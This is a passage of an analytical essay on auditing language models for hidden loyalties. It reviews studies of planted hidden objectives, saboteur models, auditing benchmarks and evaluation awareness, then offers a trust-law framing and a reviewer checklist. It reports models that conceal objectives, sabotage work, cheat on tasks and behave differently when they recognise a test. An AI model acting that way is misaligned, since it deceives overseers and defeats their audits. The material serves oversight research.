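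Training data can show where a preference came from. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) reported that audits from outside rarely detected a narrowly planted loyalty, while checks of the training data did better. But only the developer can supply the data, and an auditor may struggle to tell whether it is complete. A search may also find nothing suspicious if the preference grew out of ordinary material, such as the newspaper articles from which Grok could have learned who owned xAI.

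The developer's other records include its contracts, its instructions to the people who rate answers, and its log of who changed the training and why. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, covers the monitoring of training data and the model's ability to reason opaquely and keep secrets. Such records can show what the developer intended, which tests of the model cannot. Internal files provided the decisive evidence against Schwab and Practice Fusion. An auditor needs a contract or a legal power to obtain a developer's records, and the people who wrote them may have had reasons to leave things out. The records also cannot include a preference that nobody at the company noticed.

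### Blind tests of auditors

To test whether auditors can detect a hidden objective, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained the model to seek high scores from the software that graded its answers in training, even if its answers got worse, and not to admit it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

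Three teams had the model itself and its training data, and all three found the planted objective. The fourth had only the access an outside customer has, and failed. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but one failure is limited evidence, since that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The objective was also closer to flattery than to loyalty, because it was to please a grader rather than to benefit anyone in particular.

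Anthropic later gave the same challenge to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without learning the answer. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded only 13 per cent of the time, partly because it often fixated on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Success depended mainly on tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. The researchers had used the challenge while developing the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

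AuditBench is a broader test, with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. In each attempt, the investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Attempts that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a standard automated audit of the model | 30.9% |
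| Conversation, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI model that writes many openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |

More information sometimes made the investigator less accurate. Having the standard audit helped it identify models that deferred to users' mistakes (41 of 64 attempts, against 17 without the audit) but made it worse at identifying models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60). Investigators that read the audit's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often. A human reviewer who starts with a developer's own report could also question the model too little.

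Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The tools' average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group most resembles the models that auditors will face. They add that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

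Every AuditBench model had something to find, so the benchmark cannot show how often an investigator would accuse an innocent model. Treutlein and colleagues prepared five versions of Claude, of which three would sabotage work at Anthropic and two were innocent. They ran the company's usual automated audit, which produced about 2,100 conversations for each model. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs had two hours to judge them. He got all five right, with more than 97 per cent confidence that each saboteur was one. He put the chance that each innocent model was a saboteur at under 50 per cent, but did not rule it out.

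The automated audit by itself exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but its averages and summaries covered thousands of conversations and obscured this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour. The test was also easy, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

### What a clean audit is worth

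These detection rates make it possible to estimate how much a clean audit should reassure someone. Let *q* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden loyalty, and let *d* be the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never accuses an innocent model, the probability of a hidden loyalty after a clean result is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty. If the audit is as good as the best tool in AuditBench (*d* = 0.58), a clean result lowers that to about 4.5 per cent. If it is as good as the average tool on the hardest models (*d* = 0.222), a clean result lowers it only to about 8 per cent. The 10 per cent is invented, and real loyalties may be easier or harder to find than planted behaviours. But the formula shows that if a developer reports a clean result without a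 detection rate, the reviewer can't tell how much it should reassure her.

### What developers' own audits report

Developers publish audit results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents. The estimate was still "low" in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later.

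These verdicts don't establish whether a model is loyal to its users. A model could steer every saver towards its developer's funds without coming close to causing a catastrophe. Lange cites Gabriel and Keeling's (2025) observation that the usual definitions of the alignment problem have tended to leave out AI systems that advance a developer's interests at users' expense. Developers mainly audit for behaviour they don't want. Any company, including Anthropic, has less reason to look for a model that slightly favours the company than for one that sabotages it.

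The newest results also raise doubts about whether tests resemble ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026), discusses the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit conversations, Anthropic's investigators judged from the model's internal activity that it had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

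Another experiment, by peralice, gives some idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. The model was Fable 5.2, which according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with different safeguards. Given a task in which it could cheat, Fable 5.2 did so 34 per cent of the time. When peralice added one sentence saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour, it cheated 7 per cent of the time. An auditor who had seen only the second figure would have underestimated the rate of cheating by a factor of about five. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and cheating on a task is not the same as favouring someone.

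The choice of evaluators is another weakness. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that they come largely from the same family of models, so they may agree because they share assumptions. This matters especially for hidden loyalties, because if a company's models all mildly favor its products, the model that judges the answers may not flag the bias.

Outsiders have begun to review the cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, compares that card with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. The aim was to assess transparency and verifiability, not to test the models directly. A review like this can reveal that a developer left something out of a card, but it can't detect a loyalty that the developer missed.

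### What carries over from trust law

Courts cannot observe a trustee's motives, so the law removes temptations, requires trustees to account for their conduct, and takes away unauthorized gains. An auditor can examine a model's internal workings more directly than a court can examine a trustee's motives, but the results are still too unreliable to replace these legal safeguards.

A trustee who sells his shares in a company no longer has a financial reason to favour it. A model owns nothing, so the financial temptation is its developer's, and it arises when the developer chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward. Lange argued that correcting a model's answers leaves the developer's conflict of interest in place. Ending the conflict doesn't correct the answers either, because a model that learned to prefer a hotel chain while its developer had a deal with that chain will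 go on recommending it after the deal ends. The ban on conflicts therefore has to apply before and during training. If a conflict comes to light later, the developer should have to test the model for its effects and retrain it if necessary.

Of a trustee's duties, the duty to account carries over best to AI systems. The developer can preserve the exact version of a model that people used, along with its training data and conversations. An auditor can then question that version years later, when a human trustee's memory would have faded and his letters might be gone. But the developer has to provide the account and has an interest in what it shows, so a reviewer needs the power to demand the original model and records.

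Taking away gains works only against people and companies. Because detection rates are poor, the deterrence formula would also require a heavy extra penalty, about 3.5 times the gain if a developer had a 22 per cent chance of being caught. The remedy is much weaker if the loyalty is political, because influence over millions of conversations may produce no profit to hand over. It also falls on the wrong party if an employee or an outsider planted the loyalty without the developer's knowledge. The developer might then have breached its duty of care by failing to protect the model's training, but it would not have been disloyal.

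If tests show that a model favours its developer's products, a court could act on the developer's stake alone, as in *Keech*, whatever the model's objective. This would not work if the model were loyal to someone whose stake is unknown, so audits of the model itself matter most in such cases.

### A checklist for a reviewer

A reviewer might be a regulator, a certifier or a large customer. These are the main things she should ask a developer for:

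| Request | What a good answer would establish | What it would not establish |
|---|---|---|
| A list of the people and organisations that own, fund or pay the developer, or could influence training | Whom a hidden loyalty would most plausibly favour | That nobody else could have influenced the model |
| The exact version of the model in use, with its system prompts | That the audit applies to the product people are using | Anything about the next version |
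| Tests that change only who benefits, such as the developer or a rival | Whether the model favours those names in those situations | How it treats other names or situations |
| An independent search of the training data for those names | Whether the data supplied contains material that could have created a preference | That the data is complete |
| Full conversations and reasoning from the audit, starting with the most worrying | Whether the summary left out serious evidence | That the model wrote down all its reasons |
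| Results of the same audit on models with planted loyalties and on innocent models | How often the audit misses a loyalty or raises a false alarm | How well it would detect an unplanted loyalty |
| Measurements of how the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test | How far the test results apply to ordinary use | That the model behaves identically when nobody is testing it |
| Records of who could change the training, and who approved each change | Who is responsible if the audit finds something | That nobody made an unrecorded change |

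A company may have good reasons to protect trade secrets or users' privacy, so its refusal to show a reviewer material does not prove disloyalty. The reviewer should then ask the company to show the material to an independent auditor under a duty of confidence. If the company won't, she should not certify the model as loyal.

If all the answers are good, she can conclude that competent people with proper access looked for specific loyalties in one version of the model and did not find them, but not that the model has no hidden loyalties. If she does find an odd preference, that alone does not show that somebody planted it.
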